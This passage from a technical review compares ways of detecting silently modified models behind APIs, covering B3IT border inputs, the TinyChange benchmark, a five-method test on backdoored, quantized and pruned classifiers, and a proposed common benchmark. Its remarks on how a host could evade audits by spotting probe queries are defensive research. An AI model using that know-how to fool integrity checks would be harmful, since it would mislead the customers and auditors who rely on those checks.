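At an exact tie, p is one half and the ratio is δ/(2τ), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If there is any gap, one token eventually gets almost all the probability, so the square root shrinks much faster than 1/τ grows and the ratio goes to zero. The values for δ = 0.001 are as follows.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
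| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | practically 0 |

The best possible test needs about 6.2/SNR² replies to detect the modification 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. That is about 25 million replies at a temperature of 1 and 25 at a temperature of 0.001, if the tie is exact.

Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version, for any number of tokens and for small changes to all the weights. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio also approaches zero if a single token has the highest logit, but diverges if at least two tokens tie for it. The ratio diverges for almost every direction in which the weights could move, except those that shift all the tied logits equally and so preserve the tie.

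The proof treats logits as real numbers, which would almost never tie exactly. Chauvin and colleagues still found many border inputs, which they attribute to limited precision and numerical variation. Limited precision could easily produce ties, because BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.01 and 20.04 both round to 20.

At a temperature of exactly zero, the software picks the largest logit and would normally break an exact tie the same way every time. If the replies still vary, rounding errors are probably changing which of two nearly equal logits is larger. The errors then have an effect similar to that of temperature, and a modification has to shift the gap between the logits by an amount comparable to the errors before the frequencies change much. On real servers, numerical noise would therefore limit the sensitivity, which is unbounded in the theorem.

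In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes an unexplained jump at temperature zero. As the temperature falls, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but for many providers the number at exactly zero differs from that limit.

### How B3IT runs a check

The auditor first sends very short prompts, mostly single tokens, three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. Three attempts find three quarters of the inputs that split evenly between two tokens. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three is the best number unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs, but two would cost almost the same. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. For each later check, the researchers chose to use five border inputs and three replies to each.

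The simplest rule raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the reference and the new replies. It works well with many replies per input, but not with three. An intact model that splits evenly between two tokens gives three identical replies in one check out of four, and the rule would treat this as a change. With five such inputs, 76% of checks would raise a false alarm. An auditor who wanted fewer than one false alarm a year from hourly checks would need 17 replies per input.

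The experiments therefore score each input by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. If the reference is an even split, three identical replies score 0.5 and a two-to-one split scores 0.17. The auditor averages the scores over the five inputs. Even if the alarm went off only when all five inputs gave three identical replies, an intact model would trigger it in about 0.1% of checks, or about nine times a year.

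### B3IT on the benchmark and on real endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using the wider TinyChange ranges. They found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 candidate prompts per model. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. They improved Model Equality Testing by setting the temperature to zero, but it reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for a single step of full fine-tuning was 0.87.

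The 0.90 can't be compared with the 0.915 from the earlier paper, because the models and the ranges differ. In the direct comparison, logprob tracking did slightly better than B3IT. B3IT's cost of $2.20 appears to cover all 15 requests of an hourly check, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking covers only one request. With ten new requests an hour and a stored reference, logprob tracking would cost about $1.42.

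On commercial services, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 73% of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and for 78% with more prompts and with models that reason before they answer. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so the first token was never visible. A border input on one endpoint was more likely to be one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, with an odds ratio of 2.40. For different models, the ratio was 1.07, indicating almost no relation.

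If numerical noise produces most border inputs, providers with more reproducible calculations will have fewer of them. Batch-independent arithmetic would reduce false alarms for logprob tracking but make B3IT harder to use at temperature zero.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored all 53 endpoints that had border inputs in an earlier set of 93, for 23 days. They collected three replies per input each day and reported a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

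One of the eight has been independently confirmed, unlike any of the 37 earlier cases. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on January 29 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers may be related to a similar redirection that Together AI announced on January 23.

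A complete replacement is much easier to detect than a fine-tuning step. The threshold also favours large changes. If a small modification makes the model always return one of two tokens that it used to return equally often for an input, the distance is 0.5, which only just reaches the threshold. A new model is likely to return tokens that never appeared before, so the distance can approach 1. The field results confirm that B3IT detects model replacements, but they provide little evidence about the small changes that TinyChange was built to test.

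### A step is not a unit of change

LoRA fine-tuning was harder for all the methods to detect than full fine-tuning with the same number of steps, mainly because it moved the weights less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows this in a table for the smallest Qwen model, measuring the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
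|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

It takes 256 LoRA steps to move the model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning does. Most of the LoRA scale therefore covers modifications smaller than any on the full fine-tuning scale, and a result such as "detects one step" means little unless the kind of training is specified. Chauvin's team attributes the gap to the low rank of the LoRA update, which can only approximate a full one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio fell from 3,000 to 250 while the rank stayed at 8.

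The same problem affects pruning. If a model's weights follow a normal distribution, removing a random 0.1% of them moves the model about 1,400 times as far as removing the smallest 0.1%. Distance is a better common unit than steps or percentages, but two changes that move the model the same distance can still affect its answers very differently, so it would also help to report how many answers to ordinary prompts change.

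### Updates that may round away

The team updated and ran the models in BF16, which may have erased part of the smallest modifications. A BF16 number can't record a change much smaller than itself. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), rounding always loses an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and sometimes loses one up to 1/256. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) finds that, with the Adam optimizer, weights above 256 to 512 times the learning rate never move. At TinyChange's learning rate, that threshold is about 0.0003 to 0.0005.

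Many trainers avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small updates add up in this copy until they are large enough to appear in the BF16 one, whereas training purely in BF16 loses them permanently. Even with the 32-bit copy, one step changes very little in the model that answers queries. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.3% to 0.7% of a Qwen model's BF16 weights changed per step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

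The TinyChange paper doesn't name the optimizer or give the precision of any second copy of the weights, so it's unclear how much of each update survived rounding. If Adam moved each of the small Qwen model's 500 million weights by 10⁻⁶, the distance after one step would be about 0.022, or 1,700 times the reported figure. If only 0.5% of the weights moved, the distance would be 0.0016, still about 120 times the reported figure. Rounding of ordinary Adam steps therefore doesn't explain the figure by itself. The team may have used an optimizer with smaller steps or scaled the distance in some way.

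The distances also grow faster than the number of steps. From 16 steps to 256, a 16-fold increase, the distance grew 27-fold for full fine-tuning and 147-fold for LoRA. Even if they all pointed the same way, steps of equal size would increase the distance only 16-fold. The pattern could arise if updates accumulate in a higher-precision copy of the weights and only gradually become visible in BF16, but so could a learning rate that starts low and rises.

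A single step of full fine-tuning must have changed some stored weights, since the methods detect it well above chance. It is less certain that one step of LoRA did. If the team merged such a small update into BF16 weights, the result may be identical to the original model, and an AUC of 0.5 would then be correct. The variants with the least noise on the 2026 scale may also be unchanged, since noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻³⁰ would typically be too small to change any BF16 weight larger than about 0.0000005. Counting the stored weights that differ between each variant and its original would show which variants are really modified, and takes very little computation.

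### Modifications the benchmark leaves out

Both papers mention providers who quietly serve quantized models as a reason for monitoring, and the first also warns of backdoors. The list of variants includes neither quantized nor backdoored models. Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for quantization, because quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a fixed grid and so moves it by at most half the distance between points. The fine-tuning variants all use ordinary conversations, so they don't test whether a backdoor would change the first token after "x".

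The benchmark also assumes an honest host. A real host could easily recognise a customer who sends the letter "x" every hour, or the same five odd tokens, and answer those requests from an unmodified copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that had only changed its model, but neither paper tests a host that tries to evade detection. Providers can also block the method without deception. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes a request about 12 times as expensive at the prices above.

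## Five methods tested on the same modifications

TinyChange lets researchers run several methods on the same modified language models. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) ran five methods on 270 modified image classifiers and measured how often the label changed on each method's test inputs, with ordinary images as the baseline. They did not develop any of the five methods, whereas most of the comparisons above come from researchers introducing one of the methods compared.

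The five methods are IBSF, SDBF, sensitive samples, PublicCheck and MiSentry. IBSF searches for points where many classes tie, and SDBF searches for such ties where the outputs also respond strongly to changes in the weights. Sensitive samples maximise a gradient. PublicCheck uses an autoencoder to make natural-looking images near the decision boundary, and MiSentry optimises its inputs on modified copies of the model.

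### Nine classifiers and six families of modification

Hoque and colleagues paired each of three networks with each of three datasets. ResNet-50 is a larger version of the ResNet-18 used in earlier tests, MobileNetV3 is a compact network for phones, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The datasets were CIFAR-100, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. For each of the nine pairings, they made 30 modified models, five from each of six families of modifications.

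| Family | What changes | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | the output layer | AdamW optimizer, learning rate 10⁻⁵, until one probe picture changes label or 5,000 steps have passed |
| Targeted attack | the weights for two classes | training moves one chosen picture to the nearest other class and tries to preserve all other labels |
| Backdoor (BadNets) | the whole network | 10% of training pictures carry a 16 × 16 checkerboard; learning rate 10⁻³; aims for 90% success and at most 3 points of lost accuracy |
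| Bit flips | at most five bits of an 8-bit model | chooses flips that alter the fewest labels in a batch of probe pictures |
| Quantization | all the weights | 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits |
| Pruning | the smallest weights in the network | removes 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% |

The modifications that involve training used 5,000 pictures, and evaluation used another 2,000. Neither set included the pictures used to make the methods' test inputs.

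Stopping last-layer fine-tuning at the first changed label makes the modifications more comparable across networks, because the same learning rate and number of steps can change two networks by very different amounts. It also keeps the modifications very small. Quantization and pruning use fixed settings, and each includes both mild and severe changes.

The bit-flip attacker here tries to go unnoticed, whereas Bai and colleagues flipped the single most damaging bit in the IBSF experiments. The attack here also starts from an 8-bit copy of the model. If Hoque and colleagues compared the attacked copy's labels with those of the full-precision original, some of the label changes in this family come from quantization.

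### The flip rates

Each method supplied 500 test inputs per pairing, and 500 ordinary images served as the baseline. Each figure below is an average over 22,500 combinations of an input and a modified model. The API returned only the top label.

| Modification | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | MiSentry | PublicCheck | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.24% | 0.01% | 0.50% | 2.46% | 15.47% | 21.36% |
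| Targeted attack | 0.86% | 18.88% | 4.48% | 5.61% | 13.19% | 18.95% |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 30.61% | 38.71% | 49.76% | 76.25% | 79.42% |
| Bit flips | 2.33% | 0.03% | 10.02% | 25.74% | 47.24% | 48.01% |
| Quantization | 21.09% | 18.76% | 43.02% | 51.72% | 61.04% | 66.39% |
| Pruning | 11.61% | 9.68% | 28.06% | 40.84% | 61.39% | 62.04% |
| Average | 7.09% | 12.99% | 20.80% | 29.35% | 45.76% | 49.36% |

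Quantization was not a subtle modification. It changed the labels of 21% of ordinary images, about 88 times as many as last-layer fine-tuning, which changed 0.24%.

The 21% is an average over five precisions, so it doesn't measure the effect of 8-bit quantization alone. Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between the values a weight can take, so rounding errors are about 16 times as large in the 4-bit model as in the 8-bit one. The 4-bit models probably account for most of the flips. By comparison, the 8-bit classifier that He and colleagues tested in 2018 changed about 3.6% of ordinary labels.

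"Backdoor" also refers to a wide range of modifications across papers. The backdoor here changed 6.44% of ordinary labels, the trojan in the first sensitive-sample tests changed about 20%, and the backdoor in the sample-pairs experiments changed 0.86% on CIFAR-10. A backdoor detection rate is hard to interpret without this figure.

### Sensitive samples and the wrong side of the baseline

In four of the six modification families, sensitive samples flipped less often than ordinary images. For last-layer fine-tuning, they flipped two or three times in 22,500 attempts, compared with about 54 times for ordinary images. For bit flips, the rates were 0.03% for sensitive samples and 2.33% for ordinary images. The differences for quantization and pruning are only about two percentage points and could depend on a few of the nine pairings. Sensitive samples have a higher average flip rate than ordinary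 images, 12.99% against 7.09%, only because of the backdoor and the targeted attack.

This result is strange because He and colleagues designed the method to make the model's outputs as sensitive as possible to its parameters. It is even stranger for last-layer fine-tuning, since the search concentrates on those weights.

A likely part of the explanation is the quantity that the search maximises. The version in this comparison uses the gradient of a combined *log* probability over a fixed set of classes. In the two-weight example above, the gradient of the probability p was the input multiplied by p(1 − p), which is largest on the decision boundary. The logarithm removes this preference. If the combination is a simple sum over both answers, the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is the input multiplied by

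1 − 2p,

which is zero on the boundary and grows as the model becomes more confident. Squaring the length of this gradient gives input B, whose label never flipped, a sensitivity of 0.84. Input C, which exposed the modification, gets 0.0003. An owner who used this measure would choose B and see no change.

The actual combination may be more complicated, but any measure that favours confidently classified images would produce the pattern in the table. A confident label changes only when the modification is large. The targeted attack, which rewrites the weights for two classes, flipped 18.88% of the sensitive samples, while the much gentler fine-tuning of the same layer flipped almost none. A few ordinary images lie close to a boundary, so some flip after even a slight change.

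Bai and colleagues had argued that sensitive samples worked well against a trojan because that attack heavily changed the output layer. Judging by the new figures, the size of the change within a layer seems to matter more than which layer is changed. Sensitive samples may still work well for an owner who sees the probabilities, so the five methods might rank quite differently with an API that returns them.

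### How rankings and margins change

SDBF had the highest flip rate in every family. These results, from a different group, support the claim by Bai and colleagues that SDBF is more sensitive than earlier label-only methods. It flipped 38% more inputs than IBSF after last-layer fine-tuning and 44% more after the targeted attack, but only 1% to 2% more after pruning and bit flips. The idealised calculation for near-ties predicts roughly this pattern, since steepness matters most for very small modifications.

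The ranking below first place depends on the modification. Sensitive samples came last in five families of modifications but nearly tied for first on the targeted attack, ahead of IBSF. They appeared more than three times as sensitive as PublicCheck on that attack but completely ineffective on bit flips, so testing either modification alone would have been misleading.

The size of a method's advantage also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. SDBF's flip rate is 45 percentage points higher than that of ordinary images on quantization and 21 points higher on last-layer fine-tuning. As a ratio, its flip rate is about 3 times that of ordinary images on quantization and 89 times on last-layer fine-tuning. The ratio is the better guide to how many queries an owner saves, at least when flip rates are low.

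PublicCheck's results are consistent with its inputs lying near ties between two classes. The predicted class of such an input should change about half the time after a large modification, and the measured rates were 49.76% for the backdoor and 51.72% for quantization. IBSF and SDBF aim for ties between more classes. SDBF aims for ten, and the idealised limit for a ten-way tie is 90%. On the backdoor, IBSF and SDBF reached 76% and 79% respectively.

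MiSentry flipped only 0.50% of its test inputs after last-layer fine-tuning, even though it uses 12 modified models per pairing to prepare them. One reason may be its entropy limit, which keeps the model about as certain of the test inputs as it is of ordinary images and so excludes many near-ties. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K, tightening this limit from its loosest to its strictest setting lowered MiSentry's average flip rate from 26.8% to 17.6%.

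Hoque and colleagues also find that more sensitive test inputs are easier for a host to recognise, which makes them less useful, so a high flip rate isn't enough by itself.

### From flip rates to queries

An owner who pays per query needs to know how many inputs to send. Setting the detection rate, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to 95%, where p is the flip rate, gives the number of independent inputs needed:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

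With ordinary images, p for quantization is 0.2109. The two logarithms are −2.996 and −0.237, so n is 12.6 and the owner needs 13 images. For last-layer fine-tuning, p is 0.0024 and the owner needs about 1,250. With SDBF's inputs, p for the same fine-tuning is 0.2136, so the owner needs only 13.

| Modification | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | about 1,250 | about 30,000 | 121 | 13 |
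| Targeted attack | 347 | 15 | 52 | 15 |
| Backdoor | 46 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Bit flips | 128 | about 10,000 | 11 | 5 |
| Quantization | 13 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Pruning | 25 | 30 | 6 | 4 |

"Detects tampering with 13 queries" could therefore describe ordinary photographs used against quantization, or the best of the five methods used against a change that hardly alters the model. On these averages, an owner worried only about quantization would need ten fewer queries with SDBF, which may not justify the work of making the inputs. Against last-layer fine-tuning, SDBF reduces the number of queries from more than a thousand to about a dozen. The two largest numbers for sensitive samples are very rough because they are based on only a few flips.

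The formula can also be used in reverse to check Wang and colleagues' claim that about seven PublicCheck inputs give 100% detection. At the flip rates measured here, seven independent inputs would detect the backdoor 99.2% of the time and quantization 99.4% of the time, which is close to the claim, but last-layer fine-tuning only 16% of the time. The claim may well have been right for the modifications Wang and colleagues tested.

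IBSF's results fall further short of its earlier ones. In the new comparison, a single input detected the targeted attack 13.19% of the time, while the earlier experiments had reached 65.2% with one input on CIFAR-10. Five independent inputs at the new rate would detect the attack about 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues had detected every modified model with five inputs when enough classes met at each one.

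Yet IBSF's advantage over PublicCheck has hardly changed. Bai and colleagues reported that IBSF improved on PublicCheck by 1.32 times on CIFAR-10, 0.89 times on the traffic signs and 0.47 times on ImageNet. The new averages are 13.19% for IBSF and 5.61% for PublicCheck, an improvement of 1.35 times. IBSF was broadly the better method in both sets of experiments, although the measured performance of each method differed between them.

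Several differences could account for the lower absolute rates. The new attack changes only the weights for two classes, whereas the earlier one fine-tuned the whole output layer. Hoque and colleagues also rounded every test input to 8-bit pixels, as saving it to an ordinary image file would. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.004 apart. The iterative search described earlier changed CIFAR-10 pixels by 0.00001 at a time, a step nearly 400 times smaller than that gap if it used the same scale, so rounding could undo much of its final progress towards a tie. Rounding makes the new figures more realistic for an API that accepts only image files.

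### Why the query counts are too low

The counts above are too optimistic because they use a flip rate averaged over different models. In the table of flip rates, ordinary images flip 7.09% of the time on average, so the formula gives 41 queries. But 41 ordinary images would detect the six families at very different rates.

| Modification | Detection rate with 41 ordinary images |
|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 9% |
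| Targeted attack | 30% |
| Bit flips | 62% |
| Backdoor | 93% |
| Pruning | 99% |
| Quantization | over 99.9% |

The average of these is 66%, not 95%. Quantization and pruning contribute about three quarters of all the flips, but once the owner has detected a quantized model, further flips on it add nothing to detection and don't make up for the fine-tuned models that the check misses.

The same error recurs within each family. Suppose that ordinary images flip 0.5% of the time on an 8-bit model, 1% at 7 bits, 4% at 6 bits, 20% at 5 bits and 80% at 4 bits. These invented rates average 21.1%, almost the same as the measured average. Testing with the 13 images would then detect the 4-bit model practically every time and the 8-bit model 6% of the time, and the average detection rate across the five models would be 51%. Raising that average to 95% would take 314 images, and detecting the 8-bit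 model alone with 95% probability would take 598.

For a fixed number of queries, the average detection rate of models with different flip rates is always lower than the detection rate calculated from their average flip rate. The counts in the query table are therefore lower limits, and the true numbers could be far higher for quantization and pruning, whose five models differ so much in strength. Differences between test inputs don't cause this problem if the owner draws each input at random, because the average over inputs is then the correct probability for any one model.

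Publishing a separate flip rate for each precision and pruning level would remove much of the uncertainty. It would also show whether SDBF still has a large advantage at 8 bits, the precision most likely to be chosen by a host trying to save money unnoticed.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The figures come from one group, and nobody else appears to have replicated them. Hoque and colleagues ran the official IBSF code without reporting any changes, adapted the published code for sensitive samples and PublicCheck, and wrote their own implementations of SDBF and MiSentry. The adapted and rewritten code could partly explain the weak results for sensitive samples and MiSentry, as well as SDBF's small lead over IBSF.

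The four methods that edit pixels had to keep the total change to a picture (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below 5. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows typical changes of about three brightness levels out of 255. PublicCheck had no such limit because it generates a new picture from a compressed one. The limit may have restricted some methods more than others.

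Five models per family is a small sample for each pairing, and the sample is effectively smaller for quantization and pruning, which have one model at each strength. Making more copies wouldn't help, since quantizing the same network to 4 bits in the same way always gives the same result. Measuring how much the flip rates vary between networks would require separately trained originals.

The averages also combine three very different architectures. The vision transformer is a useful addition because the image classifiers in the experiments described above were convolutional networks, but readers can't tell from the flip rates for each modification whether it behaves differently. Using 4-bit weights or 40% pruning may degrade a compact network such as MobileNetV3 much more than a larger one, so MobileNetV3 could account for a large share of the flips in those families of modifications.

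Hoque and colleagues didn't fine-tune all the layers on harmless data as a control for the backdoor. They also report no flip rates for an unmodified model on different hardware, where any flip would be a false alarm. SDBF and IBSF place their inputs closest to ties, so the two methods with the highest flip rates may also have the highest false alarm rates.

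## What the experiments share, where they differ, and what a common test would contain

Hoque and colleagues could compare five methods because they ran all of them on the same modified models. Results from separate papers can rarely be compared this way, as the table shows. The table covers checks that use only a model's outputs, since a verifier who can read the weights can use a hash instead. "Not reported" in the last column means the paper reports no checks of an unmodified model on different hardware or software.

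| Experiment | Models and data | Modifications | Smallest change tested | Access | Measure | Baseline | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples (2018–19) | VGG-16, 7-layer networks; faces, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 | trojan, poisoning, 8-bit compression, noise | noise on 0.1% of the weights | labels to probabilities | share of checks with a changed label | ordinary pictures | none, on one server |
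| Generator (2022) | ResNets; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | fine-tuning with backdoor pictures | learning rate 10⁻⁵ | labels | share of labels kept | simpler generators | not reported |
| Iterative search (2023) | ResNets, VGG-19; MNIST, CIFAR, TinyImageNet | fine-tuning, noise | learning rate 10⁻⁵ | labels | flip rate | ordinary pictures, random noise, generator | not reported |
| Sample pairs (2024) | ResNets, VGG-16; CIFAR-10, traffic signs, flowers | backdoor, fine-tuning, pruning, 8-bit quantization | learning rate 10⁻¹⁰ | labels, possibly logits | share of pairs with a flip | ordinary pictures, AID, iterative search | not reported |
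| IBSF (2024) | ResNet-20, 7-layer network, DenseNet-121; CIFAR-10, traffic signs, ImageNet | backdoors, light fine-tuning, bit flip, pruning | one flipped bit | labels | detection rate | sensitive samples, PublicCheck | not reported |
| Green-picture trigger (2024) | seven segmentation networks; CIFAR-10, ImageNet and others | fine-tuning, new trigger | one epoch, about ten steps | output picture | correlation with the expected picture | two robust watermarks | not reported |
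| Model Equality Testing (2024) | five Llama and Mistral models; Wikipedia prompts | quantization, fine-tuning, text watermark | 16-bit copy | text | detection rate | other versions of the test | fixed at 5% |
| Rank-based test (2025) | Llama, Mistral, Gemma; chat, code, mathematics | quantization, LoRA | 8-bit copy | text | power AUC | MMD, KS | 6% to 9% between graphics cards |
| TinyChange (2025–26) | five, later nine language models; chat data | fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning, noise | one LoRA step | logprobs, later text | AUC | other audits | intact models compared with themselves |
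| IRIS (2026) | three Qwen3 models; random-number prompts | quantization | 4-bit copy | text | share of unusual replies | second run of the same model | 3% of replies |
| Five methods (2026) | ResNet-50, MobileNetV3, ViT-B/16; CIFAR-100, traffic signs, ImageNet | six families | last-layer tuning until one label changes | labels | flip rate | ordinary images | not reported |

All seven image experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and ten of the eleven experiments include fine-tuning or retraining. The eleven experiments share little else. The entries in the "smallest change" column have no common unit, so readers can't tell from it whether a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ changes a model less than one LoRA step does.

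The results in the last column differ by type of model. All four language-model experiments measured or fixed a false alarm rate, because the variation in sampled text is too obvious to ignore. Most of the image experiments report none, even though many of them use near-tied inputs, which are the most exposed to numerical noise. Three of the seven also lack a baseline of ordinary pictures. Apart from IBSF and the five-method comparison, the classifier experiments seem to have used only one modified model for each setting.

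### Tests for robust watermarks

Research on robust watermarks once had the same problem. In 2020 Xue and colleagues wrote that the protection of models against theft lacked a systematic evaluation method. That field now has published standards. The standards body MPAI wrote one for watermarks, and IEEE, the engineering association, approved it as its own in November 2023. A second MPAI standard covers fingerprints as well as watermarks, and IEEE (2026) published its adoption of version 1 in June.

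Version 1.1 of MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), the current edition, uses the same test procedure as the original standard. The tester takes M unmarked networks and makes D marked copies of each, with a different message in each copy, which gives M × (D + 1) networks including the unmarked ones. The tester then applies one modification at one strength to all of them and counts how often the detector misses a mark or finds one that isn't there. The ranges of modification strength are very different from those in the most sensitive tests of fragile watermarks.

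| Modification | MPAI's range | Mildest version in fragile-watermark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, relative to the spread of a layer's weights | 0.1 to 0.3 | below 0.000001 for weights of typical size |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1% to 90% of each layer | about one weight in a million |
| Quantization | 32 to 2 bits | 16 bits |
| Fine-tuning | up to half the original number of epochs | one step |
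| Distillation (training a new network to copy the answers) | 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples | none |
| Overwriting with further marks | 2 to 4 marks | none |

Strong modifications are a suitable test for robust marks because a thief will damage the mark as much as possible while keeping the model useful. A mark that survives 90% pruning will probably survive 10% too. A check for a fragile mark that detects 10% pruning will probably detect 90%, but detecting 90% is no evidence that it would detect 0.1%. The iterative-search experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, which was enough to flip 70% of the CIFAR-10 test inputs. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the ratio of noise to weights is 0.005, a twentieth of MPAI's minimum.

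MPAI (2026) applied the procedure to three robust watermarks. One, embedded in a layer's weights during training, survived both 90% pruning and rounding to 2 bits with no bit errors. By then VGG16's classification error had risen by about 760%, assuming the figures are percentages like similar ones elsewhere in the document. Such a rise would turn a 10% error rate into 86%, which the classifier's owner would notice without any watermark.

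The traceability standard lists integrity checking among its uses but defines "algorithmic integrity" as getting equivalent data from the modified and the unmodified network. By that definition, the ruined classifier would pass the integrity check because its mark survived. The standard specifies tests of robustness, computing requirements and effect on performance, but no test of how small a change will break a mark.

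MPAI divides both false alarms and misses by the total number of networks. For any kind of watermark, a test should instead divide false alarms by the number of unmarked networks and misses by the number of marked ones. With 10 unmarked networks and 90 marked ones, a detector that wrongly finds a mark in 5 of the unmarked networks gets a false alarm figure of 5% under MPAI's procedure, even though it was wrong about half of the unmarked networks.

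Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, built the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox and used it to run a large set of removal attacks against eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if the verifier could no longer find the mark and the model had lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. By this criterion, no watermark withstood every attack.

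The five-point limit makes sense for theft, because a thief wants a good model, but it is too loose for checking integrity. The first sensitive-sample tests showed that compression can change some of a classifier's predictions while lowering its accuracy by less than one point.

Their method of setting thresholds is more useful here. The papers they studied gave no rule for how many matching answers prove that a model carries a mark. Lukas and colleagues therefore generated 100 random keys for each watermarking method and measured how well the keys matched unmarked models (30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet). They set each threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it about 5% of the time. The thresholds differed greatly between datasets. For one watermark, the threshold was 0.072 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet. A fragile watermark needs the same kind of calibration but different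 controls, because its false alarms come from running the intact model under new conditions, not from unrelated models.

The closest existing benchmarks for fragile marks are TinyChange, which covers only language models, and the set of 270 classifiers from Hoque and colleagues. A common test could combine TinyChange's graded changes with the varied modifications in the classifier set, and use fixed models and calibrated thresholds, as robust watermarking does.

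### Measuring the size of a change

The test needs two measures of size that apply to every modification. One is the relative weight distance,

d = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖,

where w and w′ are the weights before and after and ‖w‖ is the length of the whole list of weights. The other, a, is the share of ordinary inputs whose answer changes. For a language model, experimenters can use the share of ordinary prompts for which the most likely first token changes. They have both models on their own machine, so sampling need not add any randomness.

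Neither measure is enough alone. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes permutation among the attacks that a robust mark must survive. An attacker can swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function the network computes. A modification that changes no answers can therefore move the weights further than one that destroys the model. Shuffling nearly all the neurons this way gives a d of about 1.4 for typical weights, while setting every weight to zero gives a d of only 1.

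Bit flips show the opposite problem. In the RADAR experiments, ten of them reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.18%. If a typical 8-bit weight is about a fifth of the largest one, those ten flips give a d of roughly 0.005, while a is close to 100%.

The test should therefore fix levels of a, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and report d for each. In fine-tuning, experimenters can reach these levels by saving the model every few steps and keeping the copies closest to each target. In pruning, they can adjust the share of weights removed. Quantization comes in coarse steps, but quantizing only some of the layers produces intermediate levels. The test should also include a model whose weights have changed but whose ordinary answers show no measurable change, because a host could make such a change without customers noticing.

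Measuring small values of a takes many ordinary inputs. If a is 0.1%, a set of 500 pictures would produce half a flip on average. The 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's test set would produce about ten, give or take three, which is accurate enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%. Running that many inputs costs little because no commercial API is involved.

An average can also hide damage concentrated in one class. Lukas and colleagues found that embedding some watermarks made the model forget a whole class, which on ImageNet reduces overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. They recommend checking accuracy class by class. This check also matters for fragile watermarks, since a modification that changes 0.1% of a model's answers on ImageNet might change one answer in a thousand for every class or nearly all the answers for one class.

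With these levels, a method's main result would be the smallest a at which it detects 95% of the modified models in each family.

### Modifications kept from the designers

A method tuned on a modification will tend to do well on it. This applies to every method, not only MiSentry, because all of them have settings to tune, such as step sizes and alarm thresholds. The test should therefore let designers use some families of modifications for tuning and reserve the others for evaluation.

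The modifications added for the test need to work differently from those given to designers. For example, designers might get full fine-tuning and magnitude pruning, while the test adds LoRA, quantization, bit flips, unlearning and backdoors. Each backdoored model should be paired with a harmless one trained for the same number of steps on the same images without the trigger.

The test modifications can't stay secret, since researchers will design their next methods around any published list. An organiser could instead collect each method's code and run it on modifications that change every year. MPAI's reference software already requires each method to be a Python class with standard functions, so a tester can run it without its makers' help. The interface would have to be stricter than MPAI's, which gives the detector the whole model, because a black-box method should receive only a function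 that answers queries.

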